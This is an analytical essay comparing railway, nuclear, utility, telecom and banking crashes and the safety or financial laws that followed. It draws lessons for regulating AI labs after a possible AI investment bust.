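Giving lenders more influence over AI labs might not make the labs safer. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that when companies broke the conditions of their loans, pressure from creditors to cut costs made workplaces less safe for ordinary employees. Lenders are more likely to lose money on a failed investment, such as a dry oil well, than on a worker's injury. If they gained similar control over a struggling lab, they might cancel its most speculative data centers but also shrink its safety team.

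## Railways: overbuilding, opposition to safety rules and late laws

The airlines, factories and power plants in these studies mostly had safety rules already, while railways show how such rules come about. Britain and the United States each went through several railway booms and busts before they made companies fit basic safety equipment, so comparing the dates of the busts and the laws gives a rough test of whether a bust brings safety laws.

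### Britain's railway manias

A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the length of line Parliament approved each year is a good guide to speculation. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 miles in 1850, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Construction spending peaked later, in 1847, at about £44 million, compared with an entire national government budget of about £50 million.

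Shareholders did badly. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York & North Midland Railway that had first sold for £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Promoters had promised dividends of 10%, but ordinary railway shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, according to Odlyzko (2024), *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*.

Companies kept building anyway and spent more in 1850 than in any year before 1845. They had already put so much money into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return was better than abandoning them for nothing. This was sound reasoning about sunk costs, and the owner of a half-built data center might reason the same way after a crash.

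Many politicians, including Disraeli, Gladstone, Palmerston and Peel, had railway investments, either themselves or through close family. Parliament's rules stopped members from voting directly for their own interests, but members could trade votes. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private benefits, public vices*, estimate that such trades account for nearly a quarter of the railway bills that Parliament approved during the mania.

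In 1844 Gladstone, who headed the department responsible for railways, the Board of Trade, tried to plan the network centrally, and Parliament reserved a power to nationalize it. Lewis and Offer (2021), in *Railways as Patient Capital*, say these efforts achieved nothing. They cite an estimate that companies built 20,000 miles of line where 13,000 would have been enough. The state did not take over the railways for another century.

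Another mania followed in the 1860s. Investors now distrusted ordinary railway shares but would still buy bonds and preference shares, which have first claim on dividends. Parliament limited how much companies could borrow, mainly to make sure they finished their lines and kept them running. Contractors, lawyers and financiers found ways around the limits and hid the growing debts from investors.

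The finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866. Railway shares crashed again in 1867, when investors realized how much was wrong inside the railway companies. Industry leaders asked the government to intervene, but it refused.

Neither crash led quickly to compulsory safety equipment. Acts of 1871, 1873 and 1878 made companies report on their accidents, signaling and brakes, but let them decide what to install. Parliament went further only after the end of the Victorian boom that Perez counts as the railways' golden age.

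### The fight over brakes and signals

Safety campaigners wanted three things:

- The block system keeps trains apart by distance, so that a train can't enter a stretch of track until the one ahead has left it.
- Interlocking connects signals to track switches so that a signalman can't set them in conflict.
- A continuous brake works on every vehicle in the train. If it is also automatic, it comes on by itself when the train breaks apart.

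In August 1877 the Board of Trade urged every railway company to adopt continuous, automatic brakes. It thought continuous brakes would probably have prevented three-quarters of recent accidents or made them much less serious. By the following March, only 21 of more than 100 companies appeared to have replied, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The government's spokesman admitted that companies were slow to make expensive changes, but he opposed compelling them because he expected publicity and pressure from Parliament to persuade them eventually.

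Railway directors also sat in Parliament. According to Hansard, when Earl De La Warr proposed compulsory brakes in 1882, Lord Colville, chairman of the Great Northern Railway, accepted continuous brakes but asked him to drop the requirement that they be automatic. The House of Lords later rejected the bill on Colville's motion. At the end of 1882, only about six of 79 companies had complied with the Board's request to any great extent, and Colville's company had fitted only two engines and 14 carriages. In the 1883 debate recorded in Hansard, a former railway director dismissed De La Warr's proposals as "grandmotherly legislation". The government introduced its own bill in 1884, which also failed.

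Cost was a real obstacle for some companies. In an 1886 debate recorded in Hansard, the minister responsible said that the block system covered 9,583 of 10,479 miles of double track, and that the companies running the rest had very little money. He described one line that had repeated accidents, paid no dividends and had no interlocking. This fits the evidence from smaller airlines, whose accident rates rose after bad financial years.

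But a shortage of money can't explain all the resistance. The London and North-Western, perhaps the most important railway in the country, had fitted many of its carriages with a brake that was neither continuous nor automatic, and was reluctant to replace it. One peer argued in 1878 that it was too late to impose a uniform brake, partly because companies had already spent so much on finding the best one.

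Opponents had some better arguments. Lord Aberdeen had seen an automatic brake stop an express on a steep slope and leave it stuck there. Others feared that a law would discourage better designs, or let companies blame officials for accidents.

They also disagreed about whether accidents already cost companies enough to make them careful. Francis Channing, the MP who introduced the 1886 bill, calculated that compensation for injuries came to less than 1% of working costs. A director of the Caledonian Railway replied that one recent accident had cost the company £55,000, although the passengers had paid only about £10 in fares. Both could be right, because a single accident can be very expensive for one company even if accidents are too rare to raise average costs much.

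The Board of Trade's only effective power was to delay the opening of a new line. When companies asked Parliament for new powers, the Board sometimes insisted that they improve their old lines as well. For the line without interlocking, it had to wait until the company made such a request. Regulators therefore had more influence over companies that wanted to expand, which is a reason to attach safety conditions to AI data centers during a boom instead of waiting for a bust.

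### The Armagh disaster

On June 12, 1889, an excursion train full of Sunday school children and other passengers stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to take the train over the top in two parts. Its brakes were continuous but not automatic, so when the crew uncoupled the rear ten vehicles, only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held them. They rolled back about a mile and a half and hit the next train, which had left some 20 minutes after the first.

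The 1889 Armagh collision killed 78 people and injured 260, according to the official report reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002). The inspector concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented it. The line also lacked the block system, which would have kept the second train at the station.

Six days later, Channing told the House of Commons that 18% of English rolling stock still had no continuous brake and another 22% had one that fell short of the Board's standard. The minister, Michael Hicks Beach, largely confirmed his figures, according to Hansard. Seventy-nine days after the disaster, on August 30, Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, according to the Irish Statute Book. The act let the Board order companies to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes.

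The law seems to have worked. The Liphook Herald's *How an 1873 rail disaster near Guildford helped launch the modern era* quotes a reference work that says the companies complied "with an ill grace and some shuffling", and that serious accidents caused by poor brakes then stopped.

Railway workers got less protection. They had to step between wagons to connect them, and many died when the buffers crushed them. Hicks Beach had included safer couplings in his original bill but dropped them after "very large and persistent opposition", Hansard records. In the August debate, also in Hansard, one MP blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies.

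In the 11 years before the 1886 debate, 6,584 railway workers died on the job. On average, as many died every seven weeks as were killed in the Armagh accident. Channing said that a safer coupling would cost about £1 a wagon, while companies were willing to spend £3 10s. on alarms that made first-class passengers feel safe from murderers. Workers usually died one at a time, and their deaths put much less pressure on Parliament than the Armagh accident, which killed many children at once.

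### The American crash and the Interstate Commerce Act

American railroads relied far more on debt. The network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a railroad to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railroad his depositors' money. His bank closed on September 18, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Ahamed fears that AI companies could face a similar loss of confidence as they borrow more, but he adds that the crash set the railroads back by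 only about five years.

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, more than 13 years after Cooke's failure. It regulated railroads' rates and their treatment of customers, and created a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to oversee the industry. Farmers and other shippers wanted the law because railroads favored some customers and overcharged others. Lewis and Offer add that bribery, fraud against investors and harsh treatment of workers increased public anger.

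The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that many railroad managers also wanted federal regulation, because it could protect them from price wars and stricter state laws. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 didn't give them everything they wanted, since it banned pools, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue. But if Kolko was right, companies in a struggling industry may welcome some rules, especially those that restrain their competitors. AI labs might accept rules on price-cutting or financing more readily than rules that delayed their own releases.

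### American brakes and couplers

The Interstate Commerce Act indirectly helped make workers safer. In the 1880s a small group of regulators, workers and managers began campaigning for better brakes and couplers on freight cars. The commission created by the Act then published its first accident statistics in 1889 and 1890, which showed how dangerous the work was, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (Federal Railroad Administration, 1993) notes that the unions also strongly supported safety laws.

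Congress responded with the Safety Appliance Act of March 1893. It required automatic couplers and brakes that the engine driver could control, so that fewer workers had to go between cars or climb on top of them. Railroads had until January 1898 to comply, according to U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*.

They also had less reason to resist than the British companies did, because the new equipment made them more productive. They had started installing it after 1888, so the law sped up a change already under way. Aldrich's figures allow a comparison with Britain, which had dropped its coupling rule.

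| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| US, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| US, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Coupling deaths fell by 55% in the United States between 1889 and 1901, compared with 21% in Britain. The difference suggests the new couplers worked, though the American rate started higher and much of the fall came before the legal deadline.

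The overall death rate rose, however, because American deaths from causes other than coupling and braking increased from about 2.8 per 1,000 in 1895 to 4.5 in 1901. Aldrich observes that in later decades railroads became more dangerous during booms, when companies worked them to the limit and hired many new people. The same thing may have happened between 1895 and 1901. A rule that required one particular test of AI models could similarly reduce the risk it covered while other risks grew with the industry.

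Making accidents more expensive may have had a broader effect. In 1908 Congress made it easier for railroad workers and their families to win damages. The cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000, and death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910. By Shavell's reasoning, this approach works only if the company can pay. A railroad could usually pay for one death, but an AI lab might not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

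### Busts, accidents and campaigns

| Financial crash | Next law requiring major safety equipment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| British railway shares hit bottom, 1849 | Regulation of Railways Act, 1889 | 40 years |
| British crashes of 1866 and 1867 | Regulation of Railways Act, 1889 | 22 to 23 years |
| American crash of 1873 | Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | 19 years |

These gaps are too long to conclude that the crashes led to the laws. The American gap would be shorter if measured from the later bust that followed the railroad boom of 1881, but crashes were so common in the nineteenth century that almost any law would have come within a decade or two of one.

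A bust isn't necessary for safety regulation either. Ahamed dates another small railroad boom to 1893, the year of the Safety Appliance Act. Aldrich attributes the 1970 creation of America's workplace safety agency to political pressure over injuries, which had risen as the economy grew in the 1960s.

The Armagh disaster determined when Britain acted, but an earlier accident alone had not been enough. In 1884 a train crash at Penistone killed 24 people after a brake failed, and Parliament still didn't make better brakes compulsory. Armagh killed three times as many, and by then campaigners had spent 12 years pressing for the Board of Trade's standard. Many companies had already adopted it, so the law imposed new costs mainly on those that hadn't.

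In the United States, statistics and an organized campaign seem to have done more than any one disaster to bring about safety laws. The financial crash may have helped indirectly by adding to the anger that produced the Interstate Commerce Commission, though farmers had many other complaints. This history offers some support for Ramzanali's proposal to create a new digital regulator after an AI crash, because a regulator set up to deal with financial abuses could still collect the accident data that a later safety law needs.

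### When private money is too impatient

Lewis and Offer argue that governments end up owning, regulating or guaranteeing most railways because railways take so long to pay for themselves. They estimate how long lenders will wait by the time interest payments take to add up to the original loan, which is ten years at 10% interest and fifty years at 2%. If a project needs longer than that to recover its cost, private investors will usually want the government to share the risk.

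Lewis and Offer call this a rough diagnostic because it ignores income after the break-even point and treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today. At the 15% yields on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, the limit would be less than seven years. Their argument probably applies better to power plants and data center buildings than to AI chips, which go out of date much sooner than railway track.

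Most countries needed state support to build their first railways, but private investors paid for Britain's without it. Lewis and Offer attribute this to the railway mania, which they say made investors stop calculating. The United States gave its railroads 6.8% of the country's land, but Congress did not require automatic couplers until long afterward. Public money for AI infrastructure might also come without safety conditions unless somebody insists on them at the start.

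State ownership can cause problems before it begins. A British law of 1870 let towns buy private tramways after 21 years for limited compensation. Owners who feared losing their tramways stopped investing and let the lines run down, much like the company in Klein and Leffler's model that knows when it will make its last sale. A lab that expected a government takeover might cut its spending on safeguards for the same reason.

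Britain also tried returning its railways to private ownership in the 1990s. Railtrack, the company that took over the track, dismissed engineers and relied on contractors for maintenance. In October 2000 a rail broke up under a train near Hatfield, and four passengers died. Railtrack then had to replace 300 miles of track quickly but couldn't raise the money. In 2002 a not-for-profit company took over from Railtrack, with the government covering any losses.

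In this case a safety failure helped cause the financial failure. Lewis and Offer treat the case as evidence that private companies are unsuited to running railways. But the sales of American nuclear reactors at about the same time suggest that more commercial owners don't always neglect safety.

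## Nuclear power: costly plants and new safety requirements

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than railways are. A reactor costs a great deal before it earns anything, its owner can't move it, and a bad accident could harm people who never bought its electricity. American regulators also kept discovering dangers after companies had built their plants, so they repeatedly had to decide whether to require changes.

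### Capped liability and a rush of orders

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, partly because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other industry, but that a serious accident could cost much more. General Electric, unlike a judgment-proof firm, had plenty of assets for victims to claim. It told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois without a government insurance plan.

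The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage from an accident. The combined cover of $560 million would have paid for 28% of the harm from a $2 billion accident, and victims would have had to ask Congress for the rest.

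Anderson also used the bill to improve safety reviews. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It had allowed an experimental reactor to be built near Detroit even though its expert advisers said they lacked evidence that it could run safely there. Anderson's amendments made the advisers' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The commission disliked these changes but accepted them to get the insurance. British railway regulators had similar leverage when companies wanted new powers from Parliament.

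Congress later made the industry responsible for most of the coverage. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and the total available exceeds $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident used up the private insurance, every reactor owner in the country would have to contribute up to $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A company with ten reactors could therefore owe up to $247 million a year for an accident at another company's plant.

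Along with insurance, fixed-price contracts helped start the boom. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other customers. Its rival Westinghouse copied the offer, and together they lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Some designs were for 1,000 megawatts, though the largest reactors then in operation produced about 200.

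Regulators couldn't keep up with their caseload. Walker and Wellock report that it grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their staff grew by about 50%, which left each person with nearly five times as much work. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 then raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, because about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the model reactor's core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the commission was under pressure to license plants faster and tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

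By then the boom was ending for financial reasons. Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year over the next decade, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much, after inflation, as those finished in 1971. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and canceled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually canceled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973, Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* notes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not cause this decline, which had begun five years earlier.

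### Three Mile Island and the plants already built

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for almost a year. It also required better training, new instruments and emergency centers, including at plants already running or under construction.

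The industry calls such changes backfits. GAO's *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that owners of 35 older plants had spent an average of $57.7 million per plant on backfits by the end of 1982 and expected to spend another $37.2 million. Only $14.9 million of the $57.7 million was due to Three Mile Island. Regulators had been adding requirements throughout the bust, including some after a 1975 fire at an Alabama plant.

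The auditors also looked at why the NRC had required the changes at seven plants. About 35% of the cost went to addressing possible breaches of existing rules or license terms, 23% to possible design faults, and 39% to raising safety above the original standard. Much of what owners counted as new regulation was therefore an effort to make plants meet the old rules. But this included checks at plants that turned out to be fine. One company spent more than $3 million confirming that its pipe supports had no problem, while another found defects and made its plant considerably safer.

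Other backfits were bad ideas. The NRC told plants to test their backup diesel generators by bringing them to full power within ten seconds, and its own experts later concluded that the tests were wearing the generators out. It also required new water-level instruments by January 1982 without knowing whether anyone could build them. At the end of 1983, 21 of the 53 affected reactors had the equipment, but none of them was using it.

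Owners often complied even when the NRC's staff only suggested a change. A utility needed the agency's permission to start a new plant or to restart one after refueling, and an idle plant lost so much money that arguing was rarely worthwhile. For example, the staff persuaded two utilities to install chemical monitors, at about $100,000 per plant, to guard against a danger that the NRC later judged insignificant. At the loss of $720,000 a day used in the earlier example, a dispute that kept a plant closed for four more hours would have cost more than its monitor.

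Sunk capital therefore made each owner easier to regulate when it needed a license, and it also gave all the owners a strong reason to change the licensing system.

### The backfit rule

Plant owners got much of what they wanted in October 1985. Under the NRC's new backfit rule, the agency had to show in writing that a proposed change would make a plant substantially safer and that the improvement justified the cost. The rule covered new staff interpretations as well as formal regulations, so officials could no longer avoid it by presenting a demand as advice.

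The rule tends to favor plants that already exist. Suppose a second set of emergency pumps would prevent $10 million of expected harm. If they would cost $4 million in a new plant but $25 million in a finished one, where workers would have to cut through concrete, the NRC could require them only in the new plant. This may be a sensible use of money, but it leaves the people who live near the old plant less safe. It also rewards companies that finish building before regulators understand a danger.

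Industry representatives argued that the old system had been arbitrary and sometimes made plants more dangerous. Utilities told the NRC in 1981 that they had put off major maintenance to meet its deadlines, and the agency concluded that the pace of new requirements might be creating a safety problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, replied that many backfits only brought plants up to the standards in force when they were licensed. It sued, arguing that the law barred the NRC from considering cost at all when it ordered changes.

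A court rejected that argument in 1987 but still struck down the rule. Judge Mikva later explained in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that the rule could have let costs influence the minimum level of safety the law guaranteed. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to keep cost out of decisions about that minimum, and the court upheld the new version the next year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). The current text in eCFR lets the NRC consider cost when choosing how a plant must reach adequate protection, as long as the plant does reach it.

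I think the industry had a fair complaint, since even a quick analysis might have prevented the mistake with the diesel generators. But the critics were right to worry about the burden of proof. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that some safety issues the NRC called high priority had stayed open for nearly 20 years. The rule can't explain all the delay, because some of the issues were older than it.

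A similar rule for AI would probably block more new safety requirements, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a safeguard was worth its cost. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from past records, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

### Shoreham and Seabrook

Plant owners could not meet some new requirements by changing the plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of every reactor. The Long Island Lighting Company had received permission in 1973 to build its Shoreham plant, east of New York City. The company couldn't move the plant, which cost more than $5 billion.

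New York's governor said nobody could evacuate Long Island in a major accident, and the state refused to take part in the planning. The NRC allowed the plant to run only at low power. The company eventually agreed never to operate it in return for state concessions, including higher electricity rates.

Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988, however, the NRC decided that it could judge an evacuation plan written by the company if a state wouldn't cooperate. Seabrook got its license in 1990. It had cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. An older New England plant, Yankee Rowe, had cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, so Seabrook was about 23 times as expensive per megawatt, without adjusting for inflation.

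The nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quoted had expected that nobody sensible would stop a plant once its concrete had been poured. Billions of dollars had gone into both Seabrook and Shoreham, but only Shoreham was stopped, where the state offered the owner a way to recover some of its money without running the reactor.

### The Washington default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, set out to build five reactors for utilities in the Pacific Northwest. The utilities had planned for electricity demand to grow by 7% a year. It grew by 4%, and by 1983 forecasters expected only 2%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Over the same period, the estimated cost of the five plants rose from $7 billion to $24 billion.

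The agency financed the last two plants through take-or-pay contracts with 88 utilities, which agreed to pay their share even if the agency never finished the reactors. The first three plants had a stronger guarantor, the federal Bonneville Power Administration.

| | Plants 1, 2 and 3 | Plants 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | About $6.2 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Who promised to pay | Bonneville | 88 utilities |
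| What happened to the plants | One finished, two mothballed | Canceled when 16% and 11% complete |
| What happened to the bonds | Bonneville kept paying | Default in 1983 |

In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had legal authority to sign such contracts, and later rulings released the other utilities. One small cooperative, OPALCO, had already filed for bankruptcy protection because its $45 million share would have raised customers' bills by 60%. AI labs are private companies, so they couldn't escape their compute contracts on the same grounds. But the case shows how much a creditor's risk can depend on who guarantees the debt. Bonneville's customers paid for two unfinished reactors, while investors in the other two bore the loss.

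The agency also hid bad news while it was raising money. According to a staff report by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC (1988), managers adopted budgets in 1980 that, by their own analysis, had a 20% chance of being enough. That November, employees estimated that the five plants would cost another $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected the figure and adopted an increase of $1.38 billion, and the agency never disclosed the higher estimate. Each bond sale was barely raising enough to last until the next. An AI lab that short of money might be tempted to dismiss and conceal an alarming safety test result.

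After the default, the SEC began considering changes to the rules for selling municipal bonds, but it took no enforcement action. The default did not lead to new reactor safety rules. The safety requirements of those years came mostly from accidents, inspections and engineering studies.

### How customers paid for unprofitable plants

Most private utilities were in a better position than the Washington agency's bondholders, because state commissions let them recover approved costs through electricity rates. Utilities wanted to start charging customers for plants before they were finished. The Congressional Research Service (1984) describes a debate in Congress over whether utilities should first have to show that they had tried every cheaper alternative.

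In the 1990s many states began to let customers choose their electricity supplier, which meant that some utilities' plants might never earn back their cost. The shortfall became known as stranded costs. Suppose a utility still had $3 billion to recover from a reactor but could earn only $2 billion by selling its power at market prices. The stranded cost would be $1 billion, and customers could avoid paying it by switching to a competitor. California and other states therefore added a charge to every customer's bill, whichever supplier they chose. If the utility had four million customers, the charge would come to an average of $250 each.

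An owner that can pass on its costs to customers has less reason to skimp on safety, but also less reason to avoid building a plant nobody needs. By 1985, according to GAO, some state commissions let utilities pass on only those nuclear costs that the NRC had explicitly required. A utility that made its plant safer on its own initiative, or on the informal advice of NRC staff, risked having to cover the cost.

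AI labs have no captive customers, so if they recovered stranded costs from the public, the money would probably have to come from taxpayers, who could ask for safety conditions in return.

### Why operators inspected each other

The nuclear industry wanted protection from the NRC, but it also created a demanding inspector of its own. Within months of the Three Mile Island accident, industry leaders founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants, trains staff and studies accidents (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). Every year, INPO gathers chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of their companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

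The owners were trying to protect their plants from each other's mistakes. Suppose 50 companies each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and an accident at any of them would cost every company $1 billion because the public would demand shutdowns everywhere. Each company would then expect to lose $50 million a year, $49 million of it from accidents at other companies. If an inspector halved the other companies' risk, even a company with perfect plants would expect to save about $24.5 million a year.

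Insurance strengthened this incentive. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that after Three Mile Island, plant owners realized that Price-Anderson required them to insure one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC became stricter at the same time and owners also earn more from reliable reactors. INPO also did not fix everything quickly; GAO reported in 1989 that poor management had led to questionable safety practices at several plants that decade.

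Owners supported INPO while fighting backfits because either a careless competitor or an expensive new requirement could make them lose their plants. INPO also gave them more control, since they paid for it and its inspectors knew how to run a reactor.

### What AI has in common with nuclear power

INPO succeeded partly because only a small number of utilities had to cooperate after Three Mile Island. Even fewer labs train the most capable AI models, so an agreement among them should be easier to organize.

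AI labs share a reputation only in part. They compete for the same customers, whereas a utility in Ohio couldn't take customers from the owner of Three Mile Island and so had little to gain from the accident. If an accident at one lab cost each of its competitors $1 billion in stricter rules but brought each of them $1.5 billion in new business, the competitors would have no financial reason to prevent it. Competition also makes labs reluctant to show their methods to inspectors who might work for a rival.

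AI labs also don't have to pay for each other's accidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers might form a mutual insurer, which would give them a reason to inspect each other.

The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that the NRC can close a plant, while no American agency has comparable power over frontier labs. INPO's inspectors could warn an owner that it might lose its license over a fault, and owners knew they would still have to repay their debts while a reactor sat idle. Even if an agency could shut down an AI data center, it couldn't recall copies of a model that had already spread elsewhere.

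The nuclear industry had most of these conditions before 1979, including shared responsibility for the cost of accidents, yet it founded INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. AI labs might also wait for an accident unless something, such as a condition of insurance or licensing, made them act sooner.

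## Utilities, telecoms and banks: the laws that followed financial crashes

Three other American collapses, in electricity, telecommunications and banking, were much larger than the Washington nuclear default, and each led to a major law within about three years. These laws followed their crashes much sooner than the railway safety laws did, but none was mainly about physical safety.

### Insull and the electric holding companies

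In the 1920s Samuel Insull built an electricity empire out of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Stacking one on top of another let him control a great deal with little money. Suppose a utility is worth $100 million, financed half by bonds and half by shares. A holding company can control it by buying half the shares for $25 million, half of it borrowed. A second holding company can control the first for $6.25 million, also half borrowed, and whoever is at the top can control the second for about $1.6 million.

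The stack also magnifies losses. If the utility's value falls by 10%, its own shares lose 20%, the first holding company's lose 40%, and the second's lose 80%. A fall of 12.5% makes the top company's shares worthless, even though the utility is still selling electricity and paying its bondholders.

Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts investors' losses at more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion in today's money. Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935 to break up the remaining utility combinations. The act generally allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a utility. The industry had fought the bill by flooding Congress with telegrams, and a Senate investigation found that utilities had sent many of them in people's names without their knowledge.

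The act protected shareholders, as well as customers whose bills had covered the fees that holding companies charged their own utilities. It set no safety standards for power plants. A similar law after an AI bust might restrict the guarantees and special-purpose vehicles that finance data centers without affecting the models that run in them.

### WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Several of the newer local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, after the telecom industry laid far more fiber-optic cable than it could use. In June 2002 WorldCom, a long-distance and internet carrier, admitted recording $3.8 billion of running costs as investment. A company that pays $1 billion to use other firms' networks but spreads the cost over ten years, as if it had bought equipment, overstates its first-year profit by $900 million. WorldCom then filed the largest corporate bankruptcy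 the United States had seen, listing more than $100 billion of assets.

The energy company Enron had already collapsed in late 2001 after its own accounting scandal. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but reform stalled in the Senate until the WorldCom scandal broke, according to *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005). President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, five weeks after WorldCom's admission and a few months before congressional elections.

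The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee auditors and made companies disclose more about debts kept off their balance sheets. It also required independent audit committees, made executives certify their companies' accounts, banned most company loans to executives, and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. Campaigners had wanted some of these changes for years. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had pursued the idea again in 1999 and 2000. The accounting profession was poorly placed to resist in 2002, because Enron's collapse had destroyed Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron.

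Public opinion of business fell with share prices. In Gallup's polls, 28% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business in June 2001, but only 20% did a year later. Romano found a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between the stock market and the share of people with a great deal of confidence in business. If that relationship holds, a fall in AI shares could turn people against AI companies even if their models were still improving.

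### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

American household mortgage debt more than doubled between 2000 and 2007, to over $10 trillion. When borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread through banks and other firms that had bought or insured the loans. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the government rescued several other companies. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010.

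The Dodd-Frank Act put the largest banks under stricter supervision, limited their trading on their own account, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also told regulators to restrict pay that rewarded bankers for taking risks. Much of this depended on rules that agencies had yet to write, so the lobbying moved to the agencies. After four years, agencies had finished 52% of the 398 rules the act required and had not proposed 24%, according to *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014).

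One of these rules made companies that bundled mortgages into securities keep 5% of the risk, except on loans that regulators considered safe. In 2011 regulators proposed that a loan would need a 20% down payment to count as safe. The housing industry, consumer groups and community activists all objected, and the final rule in 2014 had no down payment requirement. AI labs and their customers might similarly join in opposing a rule that made AI more expensive.

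Coffee (2018) reports in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that regulators had still not adopted a rule on bankers' pay by 2018. That year Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold.

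### Why investors' losses lead to laws

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, Banner found that most major securities regulation in three centuries of English and American history came right after a crash. Speculators were quick to use new technologies such as faster ships, the telegraph and the telephone, but none of these led to a burst of new rules.

His explanation is that many people always distrust speculators but can't do much about it in a rising market, because "too many people have been making too much money". When prices fall, some of the market's defenders become its critics. On this view, a bust mainly weakens the opposition to an existing argument, so nobody has to be persuaded of a new one. Safety advocates would benefit in the same way only if their opponents were the ones who had lost money.

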